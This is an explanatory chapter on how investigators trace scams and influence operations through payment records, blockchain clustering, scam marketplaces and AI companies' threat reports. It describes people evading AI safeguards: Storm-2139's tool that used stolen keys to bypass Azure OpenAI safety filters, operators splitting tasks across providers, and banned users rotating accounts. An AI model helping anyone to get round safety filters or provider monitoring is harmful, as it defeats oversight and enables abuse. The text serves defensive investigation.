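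These percentages measure spam rather than sales. Levchenko and colleagues counted how much spam advertised each program and assumed that all its shops used the bank they saw in their test purchases. The assumption seems safe, since they found only two exceptions. But a program that sent a lot of spam may have sold relatively little, so the three banks' share of actual sales is unknown.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. But spammers could replace a domain for under a dollar and a server almost at once, while a new merchant account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman who would provide one in under five days. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks during that time, but only one bank was new to the list.

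Pressing the acquiring banks directly looked slow, partly because the sales may have been legal in the banks' home countries. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers instead refuse certain types of payment to banks known to serve spammers. A modest number of test purchases could keep a blacklist of these banks current, and issuers could update it faster than the programs could open new accounts.

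### What happened when merchant accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tried a related approach, in which a brand owner bought from a suspicious shop and reported it to the network. The network then identified the acquiring bank and threatened it with fines. To measure the effect, McCoy, who had worked on the earlier study, and his colleagues tracked 40 programs selling pharmaceuticals or software over two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and compared the payment records with the dates of about 170 complaints.

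In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint was out of use within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues then checked whether they could still buy from the same program, and through which bank:

| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
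| Did not succeed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced programs to change banks, which could cost a program more than $1 million in withheld revenue. The evidence that complaints stopped programs from selling is much weaker, because the last row barely differs between the two groups. After a complaint, failure was slightly less common for pharmaceuticals (4 of 32 accounts, against 26 of 141) and more common for software (6 of 16, against 8 of 44). However, 16 software accounts are too few for a firm conclusion. Some orders may also have failed because sellers recognized the researchers.

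The messages that software sellers exchanged are more persuasive. From November 2011, one large manufacturer complained about all the programs selling pirated software and pursued each new account they opened. A program called OEMPay announced that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Somebody wrote on a Russian-language forum, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the sellers' term for their pirated software. A Baltic banking crisis also contributed to the disruption, affecting one of the four banks that served these sellers at about the same time. Two programs kept their accounts by dropping the manufacturer's products and selling only other companies' software, since only a brand's owner could complain.

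The pharmacies adapted better. Some asked new customers for a photo of their driver's license, which made undercover purchases harder but also drove away real buyers. One affiliate said that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Other pharmacies disguised what they sold by using false business codes. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

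McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" only raises a program's costs, and that shutting the program down takes repeated complaints against every account it opens.

### What cryptocurrency changed

The spam shops sold real products. In the first study, 49 of the 56 orders arrived, and the shops wanted repeat customers and few payment disputes. Some programs that lost their banks tried bitcoin. By all accounts this failed, presumably because few customers had any and other shops still took cards.

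An investment scam is much better suited to cryptocurrency. The fake adviser has weeks to teach the victim how to buy it, and buying it seems natural if that is the supposed investment. The scammer no longer needs an acquiring bank that risks fines, and the victim has no right to a refund through the card network. In 2025, people reported to the FBI that they had lost over $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, according to the Justice Department.

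Blocking the money now depends on different companies, mainly stablecoin issuers and exchanges. The change also helps investigators, because anyone can read the blockchain without asking a bank. An investigator who poses as a victim can get a payment address from the adviser and look up the address's other transfers without sending any money.

### Grouping wallets

A scam may use thousands of addresses, and analysts try to find which ones the same person or group controls. The oldest method, developed for bitcoin, uses payments that draw on several addresses at once, because the payer needs a secret key for each.

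Suppose a victim reports sending 0.5 bitcoin to address A. Two days later, a single transaction spends that 0.5 together with 0.3 from address B and 0.4 from address C. It sends 1.0 to address D and 0.1999 to address E, and the remaining 0.0001 is the fee. A, B and C probably form a cluster, because the payer apparently had the keys to all three. Earlier payments into B and C may therefore have come from other victims.

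Address E may belong to the same cluster. A Bitcoin payer has to spend a whole amount and take back change, much as with a banknote, and E may have received the change because it is a new address and the sum was odd. D received the round sum, so it probably belongs to the recipient. If D is a customer's deposit address at an exchange, the police can ask the exchange who the customer is.

Each inference can fail. Some services combine payments from strangers in one transaction to defeat this analysis, so A, B and C could have three different owners. The inference about change is weaker. Meiklejohn and colleagues tested it in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), counting an error whenever a supposed change address later received another payment. Their first rule was wrong about 13% of the time, and refinements reduced this to 0.17%. Even a tiny error rate per link can produce a badly wrong result,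 because one wrong link merges two entire clusters. The remaining errors joined the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and other unrelated businesses into one cluster of 1.6 million addresses, until the researchers made the rule stricter.

Neither rule helps much with USDT, because each ordinary transfer comes from a single address. Analysts instead look for wallets that received the coins for their transaction fees from the same source, or that forward money to the same deposit address at an exchange. The job scammer described earlier, who gave out a new address for each request, could become traceable when he gathered the money in one place. But some companies pay transaction fees for thousands of unrelated wallets, so sharing such a fee source is as weak a sign of common control as sharing a server with many other sites.

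Blockchain analysis firms have published little about how often their clusters are wrong. Before the trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted in 2024 of running a bitcoin laundering service, a Chainalysis witness said she was not aware of scientific evidence for the accuracy of the company's software. The judge admitted the analysis anyway. A sensible investigator would therefore use a cluster to decide which exchange to ask for customer records, and rely on those records to identify a person.

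It is clearer that the firms miss many addresses at first. Chainalysis initially put illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2023 at $24.2 billion. A year later, Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the figure to $46.1 billion. Much of the increase came from newly identified groups, including vendors on Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian marketplace.

### Huione, Prince Group and the marketplaces

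Huione Guarantee was a collection of Telegram channels where scammers could buy goods and services. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with payment businesses. Elliptic, another blockchain analysis firm, exposed it in July 2024 and found merchants selling money-laundering services, stolen personal data and websites. Some merchants also sold AI face-swapping software, which lets a scammer appear on a video call as someone else. The marketplace held each buyer's payment in escrow until the merchant delivered, so strangers could trade without trusting each other. Chinese speakers call such businesses guarantee marketplaces.

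Telegram removed Huione Guarantee's channels in May 2025. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the marketplace had seen $31 billion in activity by then. Elliptic's figure of $134 billion seems to also cover the group's wider laundering business. These sums count money that passed through the wallets, including payments between criminals, and are not estimates of victims' losses.

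On October 14, 2025, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate they accused of profiting from scam compounds. Prince Group used Huione Group to move and consolidate its money, according to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. That month, the Treasury's financial crimes unit also cut Huione off from American banks.

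American prosecutors also charged Prince Group's chairman, Chen Zhi, with wire fraud and money laundering. Michigan Public's *U.S. charges Cambodian tycoon in massive alleged cryptocurrency scam* (2025) reports that the government had taken custody of bitcoin worth nearly $15 billion, in what the Justice Department called its largest forfeiture action. Because bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, the government must have obtained the private keys, but it did not explain at the time how it got them. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China instead of the United States.

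These actions did not end the trade. In June 2026 the Treasury proposed extending its ban to H-Pay, a company it considers part of Huione, to stop the group from evading the rule. It also sanctioned nine more people and 26 companies linked to Prince Group. On the same day, the Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that had hosted the internal systems of Huione subsidiaries. Such an account could be more useful to investigators than a public website because it may contain customer and transaction records, but the department did not describe what it found.

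Many vendors and customers had meanwhile moved to Xinbi Guarantee, which had existed since 2022. Reddick reports that researchers had pleaded with Telegram to act against Xinbi as well, but that the company did not. By September 2026 more than 4,600 vendors were working there, some offering deepfake tools, and the marketplace had processed at least $24 billion.

Tajin Group, the subject of Recorded Future's *Tajin Group* (2026), is a Chinese-speaking crew that sells phishing, card theft and money laundering. According to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026), it moved between marketplaces, working on Dabai Guarantee from May 2025 to April 2026 and appearing on Xinbi around May. It closed its Dabai shop before opening the one on Xinbi because the marketplaces don't let a vendor use two at once.

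That rule helps investigators, who can look for a vendor that disappears from one marketplace just before a similar one appears on another. Tajin Group's account names are less useful because the group has traded at least 100 Telegram usernames, so a username in an old complaint may now belong to somebody else. It has also traded anonymous virtual phone numbers, which make SIM cards unnecessary.

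The United States acted against Xinbi in September 2026. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that its strike force froze about $52 million in cryptocurrency in a single day. Reddick puts the total at $52.8 million in 52 wallets, including two that held $12 million and collected payments from vendors. Tether cooperated with the freeze, a court authorized the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and the Treasury imposed sanctions.

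The $52.8 million equals only three or four days of Xinbi's turnover, averaged over its existence. Losing its main Telegram channel and Tether's tolerance may have mattered more. Xinbi's administrators said they would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Scammers would probably find that inconvenient, since their victims and launderers already use USDT, and each extra conversion costs money and leaves another record. Elliptic's cofounder Tom Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but find it very difficult.

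By then, the strike force had restrained a total of about $938 million, equal to roughly 13% of the cryptocurrency investment losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025. Before any of this money can be returned to victims, a court has to decide who owns it, and victims have to show that some of it was theirs.

### What AI adds to scam revenue

Blockchain records can show what scammers buy as well as what they collect. Burns Koven (2026), a Chainalysis analyst, told a US Senate committee that this makes it possible to map the supply chain behind scams. Chainalysis has used the same approach to estimate how much difference AI makes to scams.

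Investment Executive describes how analysts started with wallets they had already linked to scams and checked which of them had sent cryptocurrency to sellers of AI tools. They counted those scams as AI-enabled. These took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

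This method detects purchases from certain vendors, not AI use itself. If Norvale's operators pay for their chatbot by card, or run a free model on their own computer, Chainalysis will count Norvale as a scam without AI. A gang that bought a face-swapping program but never got it to work would count as AI-enabled. Many scams in the comparison group probably now use AI for at least some of their messages.

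The difference in revenue could also arise if AI had no effect, because large operations can afford more tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 small scams earn $500,000 each and 10 large ones earn $5 million each, and that AI tools change nobody's income. If 5 of the small scams and 6 of the large ones buy them, the buyers average about $2.95 million and the others about $680,000. The ratio is 4.3, very close to the one Chainalysis found. Larger scams also make more payments from more wallets, so analysts have more chances to notice a purchase.

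The number of transfers fits this explanation. Scams linked to AI vendors had 35.1 transfers a day and the others had 3.89, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The Next Web concludes that the same operation was reaching more people and persuading more of them. The figures don't show whether the two groups were otherwise alike, or how many people either group contacted. If both groups operated for similar periods, nine times the transfers and 4.5 times the revenue would mean about half as much money per transfer. AI may well help scammers take small sums from many victims at once, but a large call center without AI would produce the same pattern.

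PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* describes AI-enabled scams as 4.5 times more profitable, but the figure compares revenue, and nobody outside these gangs knows their costs. The Next Web cites an estimate by TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, that AI-enabled scam activity rose by nearly 500% in a year. That could mean that fraud increased or that existing scammers started using AI.

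A better test would follow operations before and after they bought AI tools, and compare them with similar operations that bought the tools later. The blockchain records the dates of the purchases and the victims' payments, so the firms probably have the data. Until somebody runs this test, the estimates are reasonable evidence that successful scammers buy AI tools, but poor evidence of how much the tools earn them.

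### Wages from remote jobs

North Korea places thousands of computer specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They use AI to write applications, alter identity photos, prepare interview answers and do some of the work. Their deception differs from Norvale's because the employer pays them every month, often for work they do, and the state takes most of their wages.

An employer has payment details for each of these workers. One suspicious employee's bank account can lead to others whose wages go to the same account. The employer also ships each worker a laptop, often to a "laptop farm," where a helper keeps many companies' machines running so that the workers seem to be in the United States.

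Christina Chapman ran such a farm from her home in Arizona. She used 68 stolen identities to help North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American businesses, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Employers paid some of the wages into her bank accounts, and she sent the money abroad. Tax records listed the wages under the names of the identity theft victims, some of whom could have discovered the fraud through a tax bill for a job they never had. In July 2025, a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

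Investigators got closer to the sponsor by tracing cryptocurrency wages than through Chapman's accounts, which led them to a helper in Arizona. In June 2025 American prosecutors asked a court for permission to keep more than $7.74 million in frozen cryptocurrency and other digital assets. They said that North Korean workers had taken jobs at companies that paid in stablecoins, then disguised the money by splitting it into small transfers, swapping currencies and buying digital collectibles. According to the complaint, the money went to Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of a North Korean state bank, and Kim Sang Man, the head of a company under the country's defense ministry.

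The prosecutors could make this connection partly because they had already charged Sim in 2023 and knew some of his wallets. If they had been unable to name the recipient, the transfers would have shown only that somebody was collecting several workers' wages. The payments also can't show whether a worker used AI to get the job. Investigators have to learn this from the employer's interview records, the worker's computer or the company that provided the AI.

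## What AI companies can see, and what their threat reports show

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers sees part of an operation before the public does. When Norvale's operators use the chatbot to write their sales script, the company receives their instructions, the drafts and every request for changes. It also has the account's contact and payment details, and login records that show where the users connect from and when they work.

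### What an account reveals

Sign-up details can connect an account to activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That is strong evidence, because opening an account normally requires access to the mailbox. IP addresses are less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, don't offer their services in Russia, China or Iran. Users there connect through a VPN or a reseller, so the logged address isn't their own.

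Working hours and language sometimes help show where an account's users are. OpenAI banned a few accounts whose users posed as employees of a Hong Kong consulting firm and drafted emails to American officials. The users were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours and wrote in simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong uses traditional ones. Hong Kong and the mainland share a time zone, so the hours fit the cover story equally well. The simplified characters are only moderate evidence against it, since many people from the mainland work in Hong Kong.

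AI companies have records of users' conversations, and registrars and banks have nothing comparable. People explain their work to a chatbot to get better help, and one Date Bait user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three Iranian operations whose users used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but then named their institutions and jobs in conversation. A Russian-speaking user who supplied propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude help decide which staff to fire and write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

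Internal documents can be unreliable because people writing to a boss or a client have reasons to exaggerate. In a Malaysian operation, the operators' own software listed millions of views for their fake accounts, but Anthropic could not verify those numbers.

### From the account to the internet and back

Suppose the chatbot company notices a *Courier* employee who has the chatbot rewrite sixty news stories a day and then asks it to invent one about bribery. A company investigator searches the web for an unusual sentence from the invented story and finds it on the *Courier*'s site, published nine minutes after the chatbot wrote it. The site leads her to the Facebook page and the fifty commenters. She then searches the company's records for the *Courier*'s name and phrases from the comments, and finds two more chatbot accounts. One has been used to write the comments, and the other to ask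 how to move twelve websites to a new server.

The order of events matters because if the story was already online when the employee pasted it into the chatbot, the employee might only have been translating it. Length matters too, since a chatbot may give the same short slogan to many unrelated users. When a long passage appears online word for word soon after an account generated it, somebody almost certainly copied it from the chatbot, but the match doesn't show who.

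Four of the seven cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report show how much this kind of evidence can establish. In all four, OpenAI banned the accounts but did not state what first drew its attention to them, so readers can't tell whether it found the users independently or began with a partner's suspicion. OpenAI credits Meta with the lead in No Bell, one of the other three cases. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, supplied the lead for the Poipet scam network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

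### Date Bait and False Witness

The Date Bait accounts contained the records of a single business. Users translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and tracked the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team." Daily reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. One customer automated part of the operation through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model directly. A few users had described themselves as scam workers in Cambodia, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the operation was based there. The activity also fitted public reporting on Chinese-led scam compounds in the country.

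OpenAI published a logo, a portrait, some redacted messages and the names of the fake dating services. It gave no domain, Telegram name or bank account, so a registrar or bank could not have acted on the report alone. The company may have shared such details with partners privately.

The report's figures for the scam's size should be treated with caution. OpenAI describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month," but its evidence is the scammers' own messages, which suggest they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time. Many targets presumably never paid. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' apparent income of thousands of dollars a day. It also converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200.

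False Witness targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. The operators posed as lawyers who could recover the money, then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit in cryptocurrency. They used ChatGPT to translate messages to victims, create a fake New York bar membership card and draft confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

Outside ChatGPT, OpenAI found content from at least six fake law firms. Some of the firms shared the same "attorneys," gave street addresses that didn't seem to exist and sent visitors to messaging apps. Another site imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If two firms list the same invented lawyer, that is good evidence that the same operation runs both, although one scammer can also copy another's website, including the names of its staff.

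For this case OpenAI published screenshots but no list of domains or wallets. It could not verify messages suggesting that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. There is better evidence that the scam existed, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings. OpenAI called it very likely that the operators were in Cambodia, but those warnings do not confirm this.

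### Fish Food

The accounts in Fish Food wrote material for Rybar, the pro-Russian propaganda operation, and some of it appeared on Rybar's website and Telegram channel. One user also promoted REST Media, the outlet that DFRLab had traced to Rybar through its server settings.

The same user generated comments for accounts that did not declare a connection to Rybar. ChatGPT wrote seven short posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Four texts from another batch appeared on four Telegram channels, where two of the posts quoted the other two. To readers, this would have looked like several people agreeing with each other.

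These matches are too exact to be coincidence, so the accounts must have had a common supplier, though not necessarily a common owner. Rybar could have paid independent account holders to post the texts, or shared them in a private channel for supporters to use. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts reached the accounts. Some of the accounts also seem to have posted material from other sources.

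The user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including networks of social media accounts and a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa. Another document proposed an election interference team with local agents, and the most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. These documents describe what somebody hoped to sell, and OpenAI found no corresponding activity on the ground in Africa. OpenAI published screenshots of the matching posts and named one Spanish-language website that had carried Rybar's material, but did not list the accounts in a form that other investigators could easily search.

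### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan was to accuse her of far-right leanings, attack her position on immigration and stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that described a very similar campaign and listed its hashtags.

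One hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont," had begun to appear on X, Pixiv and Blogspot in late October, with images about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and the damage tariffs were doing to Japanese farming. The user had described the same unusual mix of themes before the posts appeared, which is hard to explain unless the user had some connection to the campaign. The hashtag alone would be weaker evidence, because the user could have copied it from the web into a report.

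In November, a version of the hashtag appeared in more natural Japanese, and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video. An X account that posted the original hashtag had been active only once before, in January, when it attacked a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had described campaigns against both targets.

The website revealscum.com connected this case to older activity. The user mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall," a site that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. That phrase was revealscum.com's logo. In May 2024, OpenAI had linked revealscum.com to Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that promotes the Chinese government's positions. Meta had attributed Spamouflage in 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

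The phrase is rare enough to show which website the user meant, but the site was public, so an outsider could have described it too. The link between the site and the police depends on OpenAI's earlier finding and then on Meta's, and outsiders can't fully check either. The match is more convincing alongside the Takaichi plan, which nobody could have copied from the internet.

The published indicators include the website, the hashtags and several social media accounts. OpenAI could not confirm most of what the user wrote about the operation's size, including a claim that one province had 300 people working on it. The user also recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. That record is more believable because people seldom invent such poor results for their superiors. The Takaichi campaign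 had gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the ban mainly deprived the operation of help with editing its reports.

### How other companies' reports compare

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more details they can investigate. In one case, which resembles the *Courier* but is larger, the operators used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and published a sample of the domains along with a hosting identifier that all the sites shared. The identifier belongs to one customer's account, so it is much stronger evidence that the sites are connected than a shared server address would be.

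Anthropic could not identify the agency's customers, but it suspects that at least one had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. The stronger evidence for this is that most of the fake profiles that first followed the network's X accounts had ties to Congo. The articles give little support, since only 318 of them, or under 4%, concerned Congo.

Another case involved a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, at least 25,000 people who believed the service was fully human exchanged messages with more than 4,700 invented characters. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. Anthropic published the studio's domains, app names, and a server address and the month it was in use. It identified the app store accounts only to Apple and Google. The report doesn't estimate how much money users lost.

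Anthropic also at least briefly explains how it found each of the nine influence operations it reports. Two investigations began with tips, one from OpenAI and the other from a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Anthropic says it found the other seven operations through its own detection systems or investigations, which is less informative because it doesn't reveal what the systems noticed.

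Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps organizations after a break-in. Gemini's logs can show what an attacker asked for. Investigators examining a hacked network can see what the attacker did there, but they may have to guess how much of it AI wrote. Google responds to misuse of Gemini by disabling accounts and adjusting the model's safeguards.

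Meta mostly sees a later stage of an operation, when the text reaches an audience. Its takedown reports typically list the number of accounts and Pages it removed, how many followers they had and how much was spent on advertising. It has also published lists of indicators that anyone can download. Microsoft sells access to AI models through its cloud business and has taken abusers to court.

| Company | Main evidence | What outsiders receive | Usual action | Main gap |
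|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and API accounts, public posts | Names, screenshots, a few domains | Bans accounts, shares details privately | How the text reaches the public, and who pays |
| Anthropic | Claude accounts, public posts, partners' data | Domains, account names, some server details | Bans accounts, builds new detectors, shares details privately | The customers of commercial operators |
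| Google | Gemini accounts, hacked networks, its own research | Descriptions of malware and methods | Disables accounts, adjusts safeguards | Prompts sent to other companies' models |
| Microsoft | Cloud accounts, customers' security data | Threat reports and court filings | Blocks access, sues, seizes domains | Who is behind a stolen account |
| Meta | Accounts, Pages and advertising on its platforms | Account numbers, ad spending, lists of indicators | Removes accounts and Pages | Who or what wrote the text |

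### Can outsiders check the claims?

Outsiders can usually check the public evidence in a case. Anyone can look for the Fish Food posts on X, compare their wording and see when they appeared. But the posts are linked to Rybar by a ChatGPT account that generated them before they were posted, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it did. A company could let an independent researcher inspect the relevant logs in confidence, but none of these reports mentions such a review.

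Some claims about the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI accused of being part of a Russian operation, can be checked without OpenAI's logs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute angrily disputed the newspaper *Le Monde*'s coverage of OpenAI's findings, but did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership that the institute's website still claimed. Readers can ask UNICEF about the partnership, but they have to take OpenAI's word that the ChatGPT accounts came from Russia.

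### What happens after a ban

The institute's website also stayed online and kept publishing after the bans. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic routinely reports how many banned users return, but individual cases suggest that many do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of Stop News, a likely Russian operation that the company had first exposed a year earlier. This time, the operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos it apparently planned to make with other companies' models.

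OpenAI also followed up on that operation's audience. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but nobody seemed to be sharing the videos or citing them in the media. This kind of follow-up is more useful than a count of banned accounts because it shows what the operation was still achieving.

Operators can also move to a competitor or open more accounts. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic concerned Kenyan activity that had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found a related operation on Claude. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news for livestreams. Anthropic expects that person to try again and has built detectors for the same habits. Because new email addresses are free, a ban probably works best when the company can recognize a returning customer by such habits.

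### Which operations get published

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Even before that choice, the sample is skewed because careless operators are easier to detect. In a hypothetical set of 100 operations that use AI, 40 run their own models, 30 use a company's chatbot carelessly and 30 use it carefully. If the company catches half of the careless users and a tenth of the careful ones, it will find 15 careless operations and 3 careful ones. Careless operations would then make up 83% of the cases it could publish, although they are only 30% of the total.

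The resulting report could mislead readers into thinking that operators habitually paste their secrets into chatbots. The number of cases from each country is also hard to interpret, because it depends on where the company looks and which tips it receives.

Companies may also have a stake in the subjects they report on. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that campaigned against new data centers in the United States. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it has sought hundreds of millions of dollars to build such centers. According to OpenAI, a second campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The company did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to data centers, and it rated both campaigns near the bottom of its impact scale. These are signs of restraint, although publishing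 the cases still drew attention to them.

### The Breakout Scale

That scale is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 and published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo is now OpenAI's principal investigator. The scale ranks an influence operation by how far its material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it:

| Category | How far the material spread | Example and the company that rated it |
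|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | LKM's fake news sites (Anthropic) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food (OpenAI) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Propaganda on Central African radio (Anthropic) |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | Dark Clark (OpenAI) |
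| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases described here |

Dark Clark is the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center in Latin America. It was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

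The scale is useful because it directs attention to what happened after publication. An operator who makes 10,000 posts that nobody repeats stays in one of the bottom two categories. But the scale measures spread, and a story can spread widely without persuading anyone. It also doesn't measure audience size. One Fish Food post had over 150,000 views, and Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Yet Fish Food ranks below No Bell, which had few followers but placed articles on African news sites.

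Analysts have to decide what counts as a new community, and their ratings aren't always consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. LKM's articles also appeared on more than one platform without reaching a wider audience, but Anthropic put LKM in Category 2. It didn't rate four accounts that wrote for Russian state media, even though it found that operations using state outlets had the widest genuine reach. The scale may suit such operations poorly, since an article on a state broadcaster is already in the mass media.

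### Models that no company can watch

None of this evidence exists if the operators run a model themselves. Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop runs its own model, based on leftover text in its articles, a login page on servers linked to the network, and code shown on television.

The leftover text shows that a language model wrote the articles, but a commercial chatbot could have left the same phrases. The login page is better evidence of self-hosting because it places an AI system on the network's own servers. The code shown on television is weaker evidence, since people choose what to show a camera crew. The leaked documents in which Dougan asked for money to build an AI server also suggest self-hosting, and they come from a separate source. Together, this evidence makes a strong case that CopyCop has used a self-hosted model.

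They don't establish which model was used. Recorded Future suggested a version of Meta's Llama 3 without the usual safety restrictions, but this is a guess. Related models write in similar ways, and an operator can replace one with another without changing anything that outsiders can see.

Self-hosting an AI model hides the prompts from AI companies but adds a server that investigators may be able to find. Without a provider's records, investigators have to rely on that server. If it has a login page, companies that scan the internet can see it, as they could see CopyCop's.

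The Chinese user's reports also mentioned models running on local computers. One claimed that teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this and learned of it only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the report.

Operators can also limit what each AI company sees by dividing the work among several. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for its invented characters, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit portraits. Anthropic notes that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single conversation revealed how the studio deceived people or made money. Anthropic therefore had to look across many accounts, and it shared its findings with the other companies.

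### Storm-2139 and stolen access

When operators use somebody else's account, the customer records lead to an innocent person. In 2024 Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service. A key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer to bill. The group built a tool that generated images with the stolen keys and evaded the safety filters, and a relay that passed the requests to Microsoft. It sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. A scammer or an influence operator could use the same kind of service.

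The relay needed a website, which Microsoft could seize. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court let it take control of the site. After the case became public in January 2025, members of the group speculated online about who the defendants were and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others.

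The next month Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Suspects who accuse each other have a motive to lie, so their emails are most useful as leads to check against hosting, payment and login records.

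## Domain seizures, lawsuits and sanctions, and what followed

Microsoft used a court order to take over Storm-2139's website. Police can also seize a domain or a server, and governments can impose sanctions on a hosting company. These measures stop different parts of an operation, so what happens afterward depends largely on how easily the operators can replace what they lost.

### Who can take a website offline

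Either the registrar or the registry that manages a domain's ending can suspend the domain, which stops browsers from finding the site. Neither controls the server, so Norvale's operators could point a new domain to it. If the hosting company switched off the server, the operators would need a backup and a new host.

A seizure gives the authorities control of the domain. In the United States, it requires a judge's warrant. Under one order published by the US Department of Justice, the recipient must give "reasonable assistance", and the site's visitors are sent to an FBI page announcing the seizure.

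American warrants reach many domains that foreigners bought from foreign registrars, because Verisign, a company in Virginia, manages every .com domain. For example, tickmilleas.com, a fake trading site, was registered through a registrar in Singapore on November 5, 2025, according to a US Department of Justice affidavit. The authorities seized it about four weeks later.

A private company has to sue, and it usually begins by asking a judge for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, who could otherwise move their site before the hearing. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the company then asks for an injunction that lasts as long as the lawsuit. In a June 2026 case, Microsoft (2026) sought an order requiring registries and registrars to transfer the domains to it or disable them, to block any changes, and to preserve the sites' content. The defendants in these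 cases are often anonymous and rarely appear in court.

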